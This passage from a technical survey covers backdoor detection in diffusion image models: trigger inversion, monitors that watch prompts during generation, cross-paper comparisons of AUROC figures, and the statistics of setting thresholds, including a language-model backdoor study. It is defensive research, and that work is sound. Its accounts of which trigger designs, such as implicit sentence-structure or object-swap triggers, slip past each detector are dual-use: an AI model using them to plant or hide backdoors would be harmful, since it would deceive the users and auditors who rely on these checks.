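| VillanDiffusion, standard | 11.5 / 39.9 | 88.9 / 3.9 | 100 / 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8.2 / 31.6 | 5.8 / 13.8 | 76.2 / 4.3 |

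TERD still rarely flagged clean models in most of these tests, but it missed most of the difficult BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion backdoors. Elijah did worse than chance on every difficult set, flagging a larger share of clean models than of backdoored ones. PureDiffusion did much better but missed almost a quarter of the difficult VillanDiffusion backdoors.

The main cause was failure to recover the trigger. In a test on DDPM models, the triggers TERD recovered never produced the target in five of eight trigger-target combinations. For the large stop sign trigger, Elijah's recovered trigger also never worked, while PureDiffusion's worked 69 per cent of the time.

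A complicated trigger image can be easy to recover. TERD recovered a picture of a warning sign with a success rate of 97 per cent when the target was a cat, but could not recover it when the target was a pink hat. Truong and Le do not explain the difference, so an auditor cannot tell in advance which backdoors a method will miss.

Low poisoning rates may also make triggers harder to recover. An and colleagues found that the rate did not affect Elijah's performance down to 5 per cent, and Mo and colleagues found the same for TERD down to 2 per cent. But when Truong and Le used a stop sign as the trigger and a pink hat as the target, both methods recovered poor triggers at a poisoning rate of about 10 per cent.

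Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers themselves and ran the older methods with their original settings, so the comparison probably favours PureDiffusion. Some of the false positive rates are also puzzling. For example, TERD's rate on VillanDiffusion rises from 3.9 to 13.8 per cent with the more difficult triggers, even though clean models have no trigger. Different clean models or the randomness of the search could explain this. The comparison also leaves out Diff-Cleanse, whose test on images might work better with imperfect triggers.

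### Why Elijah's accuracy differs between papers

Each later group used Elijah as its baseline, so there are four estimates of Elijah's accuracy. The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts. The figures for Mo and colleagues are calculated from their separate error rates.

| Attack | An and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Mo and colleagues | Truong and Le, standard triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
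| BadDiffusion | 100 | 100 | 74 | 75 |
| TrojDiff | 98 | 100 | 55 | 58 |
| VillanDiffusion | 100 | 50 to 100 | 35 | 28 |

Some of the gap may come from how the groups calibrated the detector. An and colleagues trained it on four fifths of their clean models, about 120. Mo and colleagues describe a training set of 5 clean models and 50 backdoored with the same trigger and target. If they also trained Elijah's random forest on this set, it would have had little chance to learn how much clean models vary. In their TrojDiff comparison, Elijah flagged all 100 clean models as backdoored.

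Calibration probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mo and colleagues still found false positive rates of 32 to 50 per cent for Elijah when they set thresholds on clean models alone. For VillanDiffusion, the fixed λ may be part of the cause, since backdoors built for deterministic samplers need the network to return a larger share of the trigger than BadDiffusion does.

Researchers who propose a new detector have a reason to tune it carefully and less reason to tune its rivals. Like Elijah, TERD did better in its own paper, where it made no errors, than in Truong and Le's tests, where its detection rates were 89 to 96 per cent on standard triggers. PureDiffusion's results should be read with similar caution until another group repeats them.

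### Running cost

These searches take far less time than training a model. On an Nvidia A100, TERD took 11 minutes for a BadDiffusion model, 15 for TrojDiff and 24 for VillanDiffusion, while training the models took 30 to 54 hours. After the search, testing the model or an input took at most a few thousandths of a second. Truong and Le report about 40 seconds per search for PureDiffusion on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Elijah makes at most 100 passes over the candidate and then generates 16 images, but An and colleagues do not report how long this takes.

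The times for TERD and PureDiffusion are for 32 by 32 pixel images. Larger images need more memory, so An and colleagues had to reduce their batch from 100 noise samples to 20 for 256 by 256 pixel images. At these speeds an auditor can repeat the search from several random starts, which would reduce the risk of ending at the zero pattern. Each extra start also adds another chance of a false alarm on a clean model, so the threshold would have to be set using clean models searched the same number of times.

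### Prompt triggers

None of these methods searches for a prompt trigger. A model with such a backdoor starts from ordinary noise, so there is no shift to recover with Elijah's or TERD's equation. Extending the search to text raises several problems.

Gradient descent changes a pattern by small amounts, so it can't search directly over words, which are discrete. The CLIP text encoder in the original Stable Diffusion has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens (words and pieces of words). An auditor could test each token individually, but there are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs. Testing single words would miss EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat", which works only as a pair.

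The auditor could instead search among text embeddings, which vary continuously. But the best embedding may not correspond to any text that a user could type. A clean model also has embeddings that reliably produce a particular subject, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. Textual inversion, a common way to personalise a model, finds such an embedding from a few pictures without changing the weights.

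Repetition is also weaker evidence of a backdoor when there is a prompt, because a detailed prompt makes the images similar in any model. Many prompt backdoors leave the images varied. If the trigger only adds a style or replaces a dog with a cat, the scenes can differ as much as usual, and the uniformity score may hardly change.

Mo and colleagues do not address prompt triggers because they expect defenders to handle them by cleaning the text encoder or inspecting the data. That could work against Rickrolling the Artist but not against EvilEdit, which changes neither the encoder nor the data.

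Truong and Le mention two defences for models that take prompts, T2IShield and CopyrightShield, which analyse the text encoder and attention layers. They knew of only two earlier frameworks that include trigger inversion, Elijah and TERD, both for noise triggers. They overlooked Diff-Cleanse, so they may also have missed a method for inverting text triggers, and new ones may have appeared since 2025.

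An exhaustive search looks practical for the single-character triggers in Rickrolling the Artist. An auditor could insert each character that the encoder accepts into a few dozen unrelated prompts and measure how similar the prompts' embeddings become. This uniformity score uses text embeddings, so it requires no image generation. It is untested as a detector and would miss longer triggers and those that only add an attribute to what the user asked for.

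## Watching the model while it generates

An auditor who has found nothing in the data or the weights can still run the model and look for unusual behaviour. The detectors in this section check one input at a time, usually a prompt, for a trigger. A company running an image generator can use them to reject suspicious prompts, but they are less useful for deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

### What a flagged input shows about the model

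An auditor who tries a million prompts without the trigger will learn almost nothing about the backdoor. These detectors reveal it only if one of the prompts contains the trigger and the detector flags that prompt. If a share p of the prompts contain the trigger and the detector catches a share d of those, the chance of at least one correct flag in N prompts is:

1 − (1 − pd)ᴺ

Suppose the trigger is "beautiful cat", one prompt in 10,000 contains it, and the detector catches 70 per cent of triggered prompts. After 10,000 prompts, the chance of at least one correct flag is about 50 per cent. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the auditor would also have about 500 false flags. If the trigger is an invisible character that no ordinary prompt contains, the chance of a correct flag is zero, however good the detector is.

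Trigger inversion doesn't have this limit, because it searches for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. The tests below avoid the problem by including many triggered prompts, usually as half of the test set. They therefore measure how well a detector recognises a trigger that is present, and provide little evidence of how often an audit with ordinary prompts would find a backdoor.

### Comparing the images

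*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) needs only the input and the images the model returns. It makes four altered copies of the input and generates an image from each copy and from the original. If the input is noise, it adds a little more noise, with a weight of 0.01. If the input is a prompt, it appends random phrases such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". If the prompt is clean, the image should change in response to the new phrase, but if the prompt contains the trigger, the model should keep producing the target.

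An image encoder then turns the images into vectors, and UFID computes a "graph density" from the cosine similarity s of each pair:

G = Σ s(yₘ, yₙ) / (M(M − 1)), summed over pairs m < n

Here M is the number of images, so G is half the average similarity. A high value suggests a trigger. UFID sets its threshold using 20 clean inputs, and each check requires four extra generations.

For noise triggers, Guan and colleagues tested BadDiffusion and TrojDiff on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and the AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00. An auditor with the weights could instead use TERD's input check, and DisDet tests directly whether the starting noise is Gaussian. For prompt triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results depended on the attack:

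- VillanDiffusion, which produces one fixed picture: 0.94 to 0.96.
- Rickrolling the Artist with a fixed description as the target: 0.90 to 0.91.
- Rickrolling the Artist with an added attribute, "black and white photo": 0.87.
- A personalisation attack that replaces a dog with a toy cat: 0.81 to 0.82.

Detection performance also depends on the encoder. Against VillanDiffusion on a Pokémon dataset, encoders trained on ImageNet gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, while CLIP encoders gave 0.90 to 0.97.

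Guan and colleagues prove that clean images vary more than triggered ones after the input changes, but only by assuming that clean images already vary more by a sufficient margin. This assumption is false for some backdoors. In one version of BadT2I, an invisible character makes the model draw a bicycle when the prompt asks for a motorbike. The bicycles are as varied as the motorbikes would have been, and UFID could hardly separate triggered images from clean ones.

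To cover this case, Guan and colleagues added a second score, which is high when the image fits the prompt poorly, as measured by CLIP. Together, the two scores gave an AUROC of 0.94 for BadT2I's object swaps, 0.90 for its patches and 0.86 for its styles, using 100 prompts for each type. The method still needs only the prompt and the images.

### Following the noise predictions

A company may refuse to share its weights but agree to share the noise estimates that its model produces during generation. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes a detector for this situation, TNC-Detect. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, and the detector measures how much the estimate changes from one step to the next:

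TNCₜ = mean squared error between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁

On clean prompts the change at each step is fairly predictable. A trigger can push generation towards the attacker's target and cause a jump at certain steps. TNC-Detect learns the normal mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for every step from 500 clean prompts. It then flags a prompt if the change exceeds this limit at any step in the first 60 per cent of generation:

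τₜ = μₜ + kₜσₜ

The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. With 50 sampling steps, the detector makes about 30 comparisons per prompt, and any of them can cause a false alarm. A fixed multiplier low enough to catch early jumps would produce too many false alarms at the later, steadier steps.

The model already computes the noise estimates as it generates, so TNC-Detect needs no extra images. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports that TNC-Detect uses 8.3 denoising steps per prompt, compared with 200 for UFID. The 8.3 figure probably covers only flagged prompts, since the detector has to check every step in the window before it can clear a prompt.

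The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,000 prompts per attack, half of which contained a trigger. The average AUROC over five attacks was 0.908 and the average accuracy was 86.1 per cent. On SDXL the average AUROC fell to 0.825 over four attacks. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise in the same way, so the researchers measured changes in the partly denoised image instead. On that model the AUROC was 0.830 for a BadT2I backdoor with a one-character trigger and 0.921 for one with a sentence trigger.

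The clean baseline has to use the same guidance weight as the prompts under test, because that setting changes the size of the noise estimates. The auditor also has to trust the company to supply genuine records. Neither requirement is difficult for someone who runs the model on their own computer.

### Reading the attention maps

Someone with full access to the network can inspect its cross-attention layers, where each token of the prompt has a map showing which parts of the image draw on it. *T2IShield* (2024), a defence for text-to-image models, is based on how a trigger changes these maps. With an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "beach" have different maps. A trigger can dominate the generation so completely that the other tokens' maps come to resemble its own, an effect known as assimilation.

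T2IShield has two tests for assimilation. The simpler one uses the Frobenius norm to measure how far the maps spread around their average M̄. In outline, for L tokens:

F = (1/L) Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

A low F means the maps are alike, so the detector flags prompts whose F falls below a threshold. The other test computes the covariance between maps, which preserves more detail about how they relate, and applies discriminant analysis. This method learns a boundary between labelled groups, so it needs examples of both triggered and clean prompts. It may fail on an attack that affects the maps differently from those examples.

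*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), or DAA, examines how attention maps change during generation. When a prompt contains a trigger, attention to the marker that ends the prompt changes differently from attention to other tokens. DAA-I treats each token's map separately and measures its changes with the Frobenius norm. DAA-S also models how the maps influence one another, using a differential equation on a graph whose nodes are the tokens. It detects more than DAA-I but is slower. Over five attacks, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.877 and an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 79.5 per cent.

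Both methods monitor an ordinary generation, so neither needs extra images. But T2IShield has to monitor it to the end, which takes 50 denoising steps in *Backdoor Sentinel*'s comparison.

### Removing one token at a time

NaviT2I, published in 2025, tests each token's influence by masking it. It runs only the first denoising step, once with the full prompt and once for each masked version, and measures how much the activations of the network's neurons change. Masking "elephant" should change them a good deal, because it changes what the prompt means. The method therefore adjusts for the change in meaning, giving each token a score of roughly this form:

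score = change in activations / change in the prompt's meaning

An invisible character has no meaning, so masking it should have almost no effect. If masking it strongly changes the activations, its score stands out from those of the other tokens. NaviT2I flags a prompt when one token's score is an extreme enough outlier, using a threshold set on clean prompts.

The computation grows with the length of the prompt, but each masked version takes only one denoising step. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports an average of seven steps per prompt, far fewer than generating an image takes. However, checking only the first step may miss a backdoor that has little effect until later in the generation.

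### Scaling the attention

The methods so far mostly wait for a trigger to cause something unusual. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the network and measure how it reacts. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ before the softmax function turns them into weights that sum to one:

Rλ = softmax(λS) · V

V contains the values that the layer mixes. Setting λ = 1 gives the normal output, a small λ spreads attention more evenly across the tokens, and a large λ gives nearly all of it to the strongest token. SET records the mean squared difference between Rλ and the normal output.

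A made-up example with two tokens shows why the reaction can be informative. Each cell gives the weights of the two tokens.

| Attention scores | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.999, 0.001 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.998, 0.002 | 1.000, 0.000 |

Weakening the scores changes both rows by a similar amount. Strengthening them changes the first row considerably but barely changes the second, because one token there already has nearly all the attention. Scaling the scores might therefore affect a prompt with a dominant trigger less than a clean prompt at one factor and more at another. Li, Li and colleagues found that the direction of the difference depends on the attack, so SET uses five factors: 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

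They measure the reaction in several cross-attention layers during the first five denoising steps. If each factor needs its own run, this adds 25 steps, or half the cost of an image that takes 50. A small neural network then compresses the measurements into a vector z. Using 1,000 clean prompts, SET finds a centre c and a radius R that enclose most of the clean vectors, and it flags any prompt outside:

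‖z − c‖² > R²

This method requires no triggered examples. More clean data doesn't always help, because unusual clean prompts can enlarge the sphere. A set of 1,000 clean prompts worked better than smaller or larger sets.

Li, Li and colleagues also prove that the average reaction grows as Γ(λ − 1)² when the factor λ is close to 1. If clean and triggered prompts have different values of Γ, their average reactions differ. The theorem doesn't establish that these values differ, and SET uses factors far from 1, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

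### Predicting the next step

The newest of these detectors, from September 2026, combines several signals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, summarise each step of generation with measurements of the attention maps, the partly denoised image and the noise estimate. They train a small network on clean prompts to predict the next summary r from the current one. Their detector, NDDL, scores the prediction error, where d is the length of the summary:

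Eₜ = ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖² / d

It averages the error over short windows of about five steps and takes the highest average, so that normal steps don't hide a brief disturbance.

On BadT2I, each of NDDL's three groups of measurements reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.63 alone, but together they reached 0.992. The low score for the noise measurements is surprising, because TNC-Detect reached 0.967 on a BadT2I backdoor using noise estimates alone. NDDL reduces each estimate to a few properties, such as its norm and variance, and may discard the detail that TNC-Detect compares directly.

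NDDL worked best in the middle of generation, in steps 16 to 30 of 50, whereas NaviT2I and SET rely on the beginning. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger's effect is not fully visible early on, and that large normal changes obscure it near the end. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, NDDL had an AUROC of 0.927 against the Rickrolling the Artist attack.

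### The same attacks, tested by different groups

The next two tables compare detectors on the same backdoored models. Both report AUROCs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The first table is from Li, Li and colleagues. It includes IBA, an attack whose trigger is a type of sentence structure, so no single word reveals it.

| Detector | VillanDiffusion | Rickrolling | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
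|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0.999 | 0.374 | 0.287 | 0.490 | 0.137 |
| T2IShield, spread of maps | 0.733 | 0.999 | 0.723 | 0.363 | 0.409 |
| T2IShield, covariance | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.450 | 0.055 |
| DAA-I | 0.748 | 0.840 | 0.876 | 0.791 | 0.721 |
| DAA-S | 0.820 | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.783 |
| NaviT2I | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.549 |
| SET | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.929 |

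The second table comes from *Backdoor Sentinel*. Its last column covers a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, a tool for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures.

| Detector | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I, one character | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0.980 | 0.452 | 0.603 | 0.495 | 0.714 |
| T2IShield, spread of maps | 0.777 | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
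| T2IShield, covariance | 0.859 | 0.514 | 0.578 | 0.501 | 0.687 |
| NaviT2I | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.858 | 0.748 | 0.658 |
| TNC-Detect | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.804 | 0.813 |

SET and TNC-Detect each rank first in a comparison table from the group that proposed that detector, but neither table includes the other detector.

In both tables, UFID works well against VillanDiffusion and poorly against BadT2I and EvilEdit. However, T2IShield's covariance test is almost perfect on BadT2I in the first table and close to chance in the second. A different version of the backdoor or different training examples for the discriminant analysis could explain this gap, but neither group addresses it. UFID's result on Rickrolling the Artist also fell from about 0.90 in its own paper to 0.374.

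Li, Liu and colleagues ran the older detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion. Their figures for EvilEdit are much higher than those of the other two groups.

| Detector on EvilEdit | *Backdoor Sentinel* | Li, Li and colleagues | Li, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| T2IShield | 0.501 to 0.536 | 0.363 to 0.450 | 0.858 |
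| NaviT2I | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.955 |

The different prompts may account for part of the gap. But in Li, Liu and colleagues' main comparison, every AUROC is within about one percentage point of the corresponding accuracy, which is unusual. For UFID on BadT2I, they report an accuracy of 71.5 per cent and an AUROC of 0.714. If the clean and triggered scores followed two overlapping bell curves of equal width, that accuracy would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79. They may have computed the AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores, so their figures aren't safe to compare with those of the other groups. The same caution applies to NDDL's AUROCs, which range from 0.970 to 0.992.

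The EvilEdit figures in the first two tables may be too high for a different reason. A detector could gain some of its score by recognising prompts about dogs or cats. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, every triggered prompt contains "beautiful dog" or "beautiful dogs", while no clean test prompt mentions a dog. Li, Li and colleagues similarly compare "beautiful cat" prompts with randomly chosen captions. A fairer test would include clean prompts about the same animal, and would measure how often the detector flags "beautiful dog" prompts run through a clean model.

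SET's AUROC on IBA was 0.929, but its accuracy was 64.9 per cent. Half of the prompts were triggered, so its detection rate was only about 30 percentage points higher than its false positive rate. The score ranked the prompts well, but the radius learned from clean prompts was a poor threshold.

### Which backdoors weaken which signals

Backdoors that replace the whole image with one fixed picture are the easiest kind to detect. VillanDiffusion, which works this way, overrides the rest of the prompt, so the outputs are nearly identical and the noise estimates and neuron activations change strongly. UFID, NaviT2I, TNC-Detect and SET all scored at least 0.98 in these comparisons, while T2IShield's simpler test scored 0.73 to 0.78.

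In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests, BadT2I added a small patch, which leaves most of the image free to vary. UFID's AUROC was 0.45 with a one-character trigger and 0.60 with a sentence. NaviT2I scored 0.954 with the single character, which has a large effect for something with no meaning, and 0.858 with the sentence "I like this photo." Masking one word leaves most of that sentence in place, so no single word may stand out as clearly.

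A backdoor that changes only one object in the image is harder to detect. Once EvilEdit has tied "beautiful dog" to "zebra", the network may generate a zebra much as it would if the user had asked for one. The variety of the images, the noise estimates and the attention maps can all look normal for a picture of a zebra, even though the user asked for a dog. UFID's added check compares the image with the prompt to detect this kind of mismatch, but Guan and colleagues tested it on BadT2I, not on EvilEdit.

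The DreamBooth backdoor also changes one object, but according to *Backdoor Sentinel*, it disturbs the noise estimates only slightly at first and more in the middle or later steps. That would explain why NaviT2I, which uses only the first step, scored 0.658 while TNC-Detect scored 0.813.

Researchers have tested style backdoors less. Guan and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 for a style and an attribute are moderately good. Neither of the two larger comparisons reports a separate result for styles, so it is unclear how well signals from inside the network detect style backdoors.

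Implicit triggers weaken nearly every signal. IBA was designed to reduce the traces it leaves inside the model, and its trigger is an ordinary sentence structure. NaviT2I scored 0.549, close to chance, because there is no odd word to mask. T2IShield's covariance test scored 0.055, so it nearly always ranked triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its scores would work for IBA but make it fail on Rickrolling the Artist, and an auditor doesn't know which attack to expect. DAA-S still separated the prompts to some extent, scoring 0.783, and SET did better.

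### From a flagged prompt to the trigger

A flag becomes more useful to an auditor if it leads to the trigger. NDDL replaces each word in a flagged prompt with several words that carry little meaning and recalculates the anomaly score. The drop for word i is:

Cᵢ = score of the prompt − median score after replacing word i

A large drop marks the word as part of the trigger. Using several replacements reduces the risk of being misled by one that happens to disturb the model. Li, Liu and colleagues report that this method identified every token of the trigger in 98.8 per cent of prompts when the trigger was one token, 96.0 per cent when it was a special character and 89.2 per cent when it was a whole sentence. The method has no obvious way to identify a trigger like IBA's, which consists of how the words are arranged.

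The auditor can then test the suspected trigger directly by adding it to unrelated prompts, generating images with and without it from the same starting noise, and looking for a change that its meaning doesn't explain. For an object swap such as EvilEdit's, the phrase has to stay in a prompt where it fits, and it's better to compare the output with a clean base model's. If the base model draws a cat for "beautiful cat" and the suspect model repeatedly draws a zebra, that is strong evidence that the suspect model itself has a backdoor.

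## Setting a threshold and measuring error rates

The detectors in the previous sections assign a score to a model, an image or a prompt. To act on that score, an auditor needs a threshold and an estimate of its error rate on material from unknown sources. Published accuracy figures are rarely enough to determine either.

### From a score to a decision

The auditor first scores clean items that are as similar as possible to those they will screen. They then choose a false positive rate they can tolerate and set the threshold that gives it. After that, they measure the detection rate on poisoned items that were not used to choose the threshold. This order keeps the auditor from missing a useless threshold because the AUROC is good, as could have happened in the BadReward audit.

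A simple method is to sort the scores of n clean models and use the kth highest as the threshold. If a new clean model comes from the same source as the others, the chance of flagging it is:

k / (n + 1)

A target false positive rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 clean models, and 0.1 per cent requires 999. These rates are averages over all the clean sets the auditor might have drawn. With 99 models, one set in twenty would give a threshold whose actual false positive rate is about 3 per cent or more, so the auditor should check the rate on a second clean set.

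The condition about the source is easy to break. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared small language models with clean fine-tunes of the same base and flagged any model that scored above every held-out clean one. This threshold flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight update to the typical size of a clean one removed both false alarms without causing any backdoored model to be missed. For one base model, the threshold was set from a single held-out clean model, so another clean model from the same source would have an even chance of exceeding it.

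Detectors that output a probability can still need calibration. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that ran detection competitions on classifiers, language models and other systems. In one round on malware detectors, a method based on weight statistics had an AUROC of 0.72, so its ranking was of some use. But its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50 per cent" every time.

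### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a sharing site holds 10,000 checkpoints, of which 10 have a backdoor. If π is the share with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a detector with a detection rate of 95 per cent.

| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
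| Backdoored checkpoints flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Clean checkpoints flagged | about 500 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.9% | 49% |

At a 5 per cent false positive rate, someone would have to investigate about 54 alarms for each backdoor found, compared with about two at 0.1 per cent. A stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate too. If the detection rate fell to 50 per cent at the 0.1 per cent false positive rate, the site would find five backdoors and a third of the alarms would be correct. That may still be preferable if each investigation takes a day.

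Passing the test also lowers the chance that a checkpoint is backdoored. With the 5 per cent threshold, that chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. Both figures depend on the invented starting share of 10 in 10,000, and nobody knows the real share.

This problem is easy to miss in test results because poisoned examples are far more common in test sets than in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack and reported accuracy. On a balanced set like that, the detector in the table would be 95 per cent accurate, and 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. On the sharing site, a program that approved every checkpoint would be 99.9 per cent accurate without detecting any backdoors.

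### How much a small test can show

When a detector raises no false alarm on n independent clean models, the true false positive rate could still be above zero. The upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Clean models tested, no false alarm | Upper limit on the false positive rate | False alarms possible among 10,000 clean checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 3,900 |
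| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 151 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Elijah used 151 clean models, only about 30 of them for testing. No study described so far had the 3,000 clean models that would support a claim of a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate.

Detection rates also need a confidence interval. If a detector catches 19 of 20 backdoored models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 75 to 99.9 per cent, compared with 91 to 98 per cent if it catches 190 of 200.

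### Models that share a base

These limits assume that the models are independent samples. Checkpoints fine-tuned from one base are not independent, because the base determines much of what a detector measures. Khilar scored every item in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. A quirk of a base model that causes one false alarm is likely to cause false alarms in many of its descendants. A shared training recipe can have the same effect.

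A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If n models fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test uses 150 clean models, 15 from each of 10 bases, and results from the same base have a correlation of 0.3, the models provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. If the detector flags none of them, the upper limit on its false positive rate is about 10 per cent, rather than the 2 per cent that 150 independent models would give. If all 150 came from one base, the test would provide little evidence about any other base, however many random seeds the researchers used.

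The same caution applies to detection rates. Khilar's method named part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, which would put the true detection rate above 81 per cent if the models were independent. But they contained only six different triggers, each trained with two or three seeds. Counting triggers instead of models lowers that bound to 61 per cent. Counting triggers seems more accurate, because in a harder test the method failed on two of eight models, and both had the same trigger.

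Tests on prompts have a similar weakness. Running a thousand triggered prompts through one checkpoint gives a precise detection rate for that checkpoint. If the researchers planted each attack in only one checkpoint, they have a sample of one for estimating how well the detector detects that attack in other checkpoints.

### What to keep out of training

A detector can also do well by recognising something that its training and test models happen to share. To check for this, researchers have to keep whole categories of models out of development, including the choice of threshold and settings.

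| Category kept for the test | Shortcut it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | Recognising one way of planting backdoors | Elijah's researchers trained their random forest on one attack and tested it on another |
| Triggers | Recognising a particular pattern or phrase | TERD missed most BadDiffusion backdoors with harder triggers |
| Targets | Relying on an easy target image | TERD could recover the same trigger with one target but not with another |
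| An architecture | A threshold that fits one base model | TNC-Detect did worse on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Clean fine-tunes that resemble backdoored ones | Treating every narrow change as an attack | Adapters that tie a rare word to one character; edits that remove a concept |

Researchers should vary these one at a time to learn which changes make detection worse, and then all together, because an unknown attacker's backdoor will probably differ from the training examples in several ways at once.

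Clean lookalikes matter most for the false positive rate, but the studies in the previous sections seldom include them. Khilar added something comparable to the poisoned models' training data, which contained the trigger "Quartz ledger:" alongside honest examples that began with phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would often have returned a word from one of these honest phrases instead of the trigger.

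Some models misbehave even though no one has attacked them. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans, and give the example of a classifier that learns to associate cows with grass. Flagging such a model is a false positive if the detector is meant to find attacks, but may be correct if it is meant to find models that are unsafe to use. Researchers have to choose between these goals before they label the test set.

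Hidden test models stop giving an independent measure of error if researchers keep adjusting a detector in response to the results. In the TrojAI competitions, teams submitted software to a server that ran it on models they could not inspect, and the organisers kept a further holdout set to check whether teams were tuning to the test set. In one round, three successive submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Later versions did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. The organisers found no sign in the submissions they examined that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set itself.

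A researcher working alone can get part of this protection by committing to a written method before testing. Khilar did this and then created new triggers, but admits that the choice of which layers to examine drew on earlier experiments with some of the same material.

### The BackdoorDM benchmark

A common benchmark lets researchers compare detectors on the same models. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe *BackdoorDM* as the first comprehensive benchmark for diffusion models. It contains four defences and nine attacks, including BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I, Rickrolling the Artist and EvilEdit. The noise-trigger attacks mostly use a DDPM model trained on CIFAR-10. The prompt-trigger attacks use Stable Diffusion 1.5, and some are repeated on version 2.0. Depending on the attack, the target is a fixed image, a patch, an added object, a replaced object or a style.

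For prompt triggers, the benchmark has GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about each image. It uses the answers to calculate the attack success rate, the share of the prompt's other content that still appears after the attack, and the accuracy on clean prompts. It also records FID, similarity to a clean model's images, running time and the amount of poisoned data. The table shows its results, in per cent, for attacks that turn a dog into a cat.

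| Attack | Success, version 1.5 | Other content preserved, version 1.5 | Success, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 96.8 | 5.5 | 83.7 |
| Textual inversion | 88.7 | 30.3 | 67.7 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 85.3 | 52.6 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3 | 60.2 | 4.4 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 | 8.3 |

No attack was best on every measure. The success rate also depends on how success is judged. EvilEdit's was 37.1 per cent when judged with an image classifier, instead of 61.1 per cent. The results may contain a copying error, because textual inversion and BadT2I's patch attack have identical success and preservation scores on version 2.0.

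A detection rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how well each planted backdoor works. A checkpoint whose trigger works 4.4 per cent of the time hardly has a backdoor, and missing it is a different kind of error from missing one whose trigger works every time.

The benchmark provides much less evidence on defences. TERD's input check correctly classified all clean and triggered noise for three attacks. This is a useful replication because the group that ran the test had no detector of its own to promote. However, the test used CIFAR-10 with a grey box and a Hello Kitty picture as triggers, a setting close to TERD's original tests. The benchmark does not report how TERD classified whole models.

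Lin and colleagues measured whether Elijah and T2IShield removed the backdoors. Elijah had no measurable effect on the target images of InviBackdoor, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger. With T2IShield, the success rates of all five object backdoors fell to zero, but so did accuracy on clean prompts, so the defence either ruined the models or did not run properly. Lin and colleagues don't explain this result. With the fourth defence, which replaces words in the prompt with synonyms, BadT2I's success rate rose from 40.3 to 83.3 per cent.

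Lin and colleagues also found that attention maps became similar for VillanDiffusion's prompt trigger but stayed distinct for EvilEdit. This supports the poor results that two other groups got when they ran T2IShield on EvilEdit.

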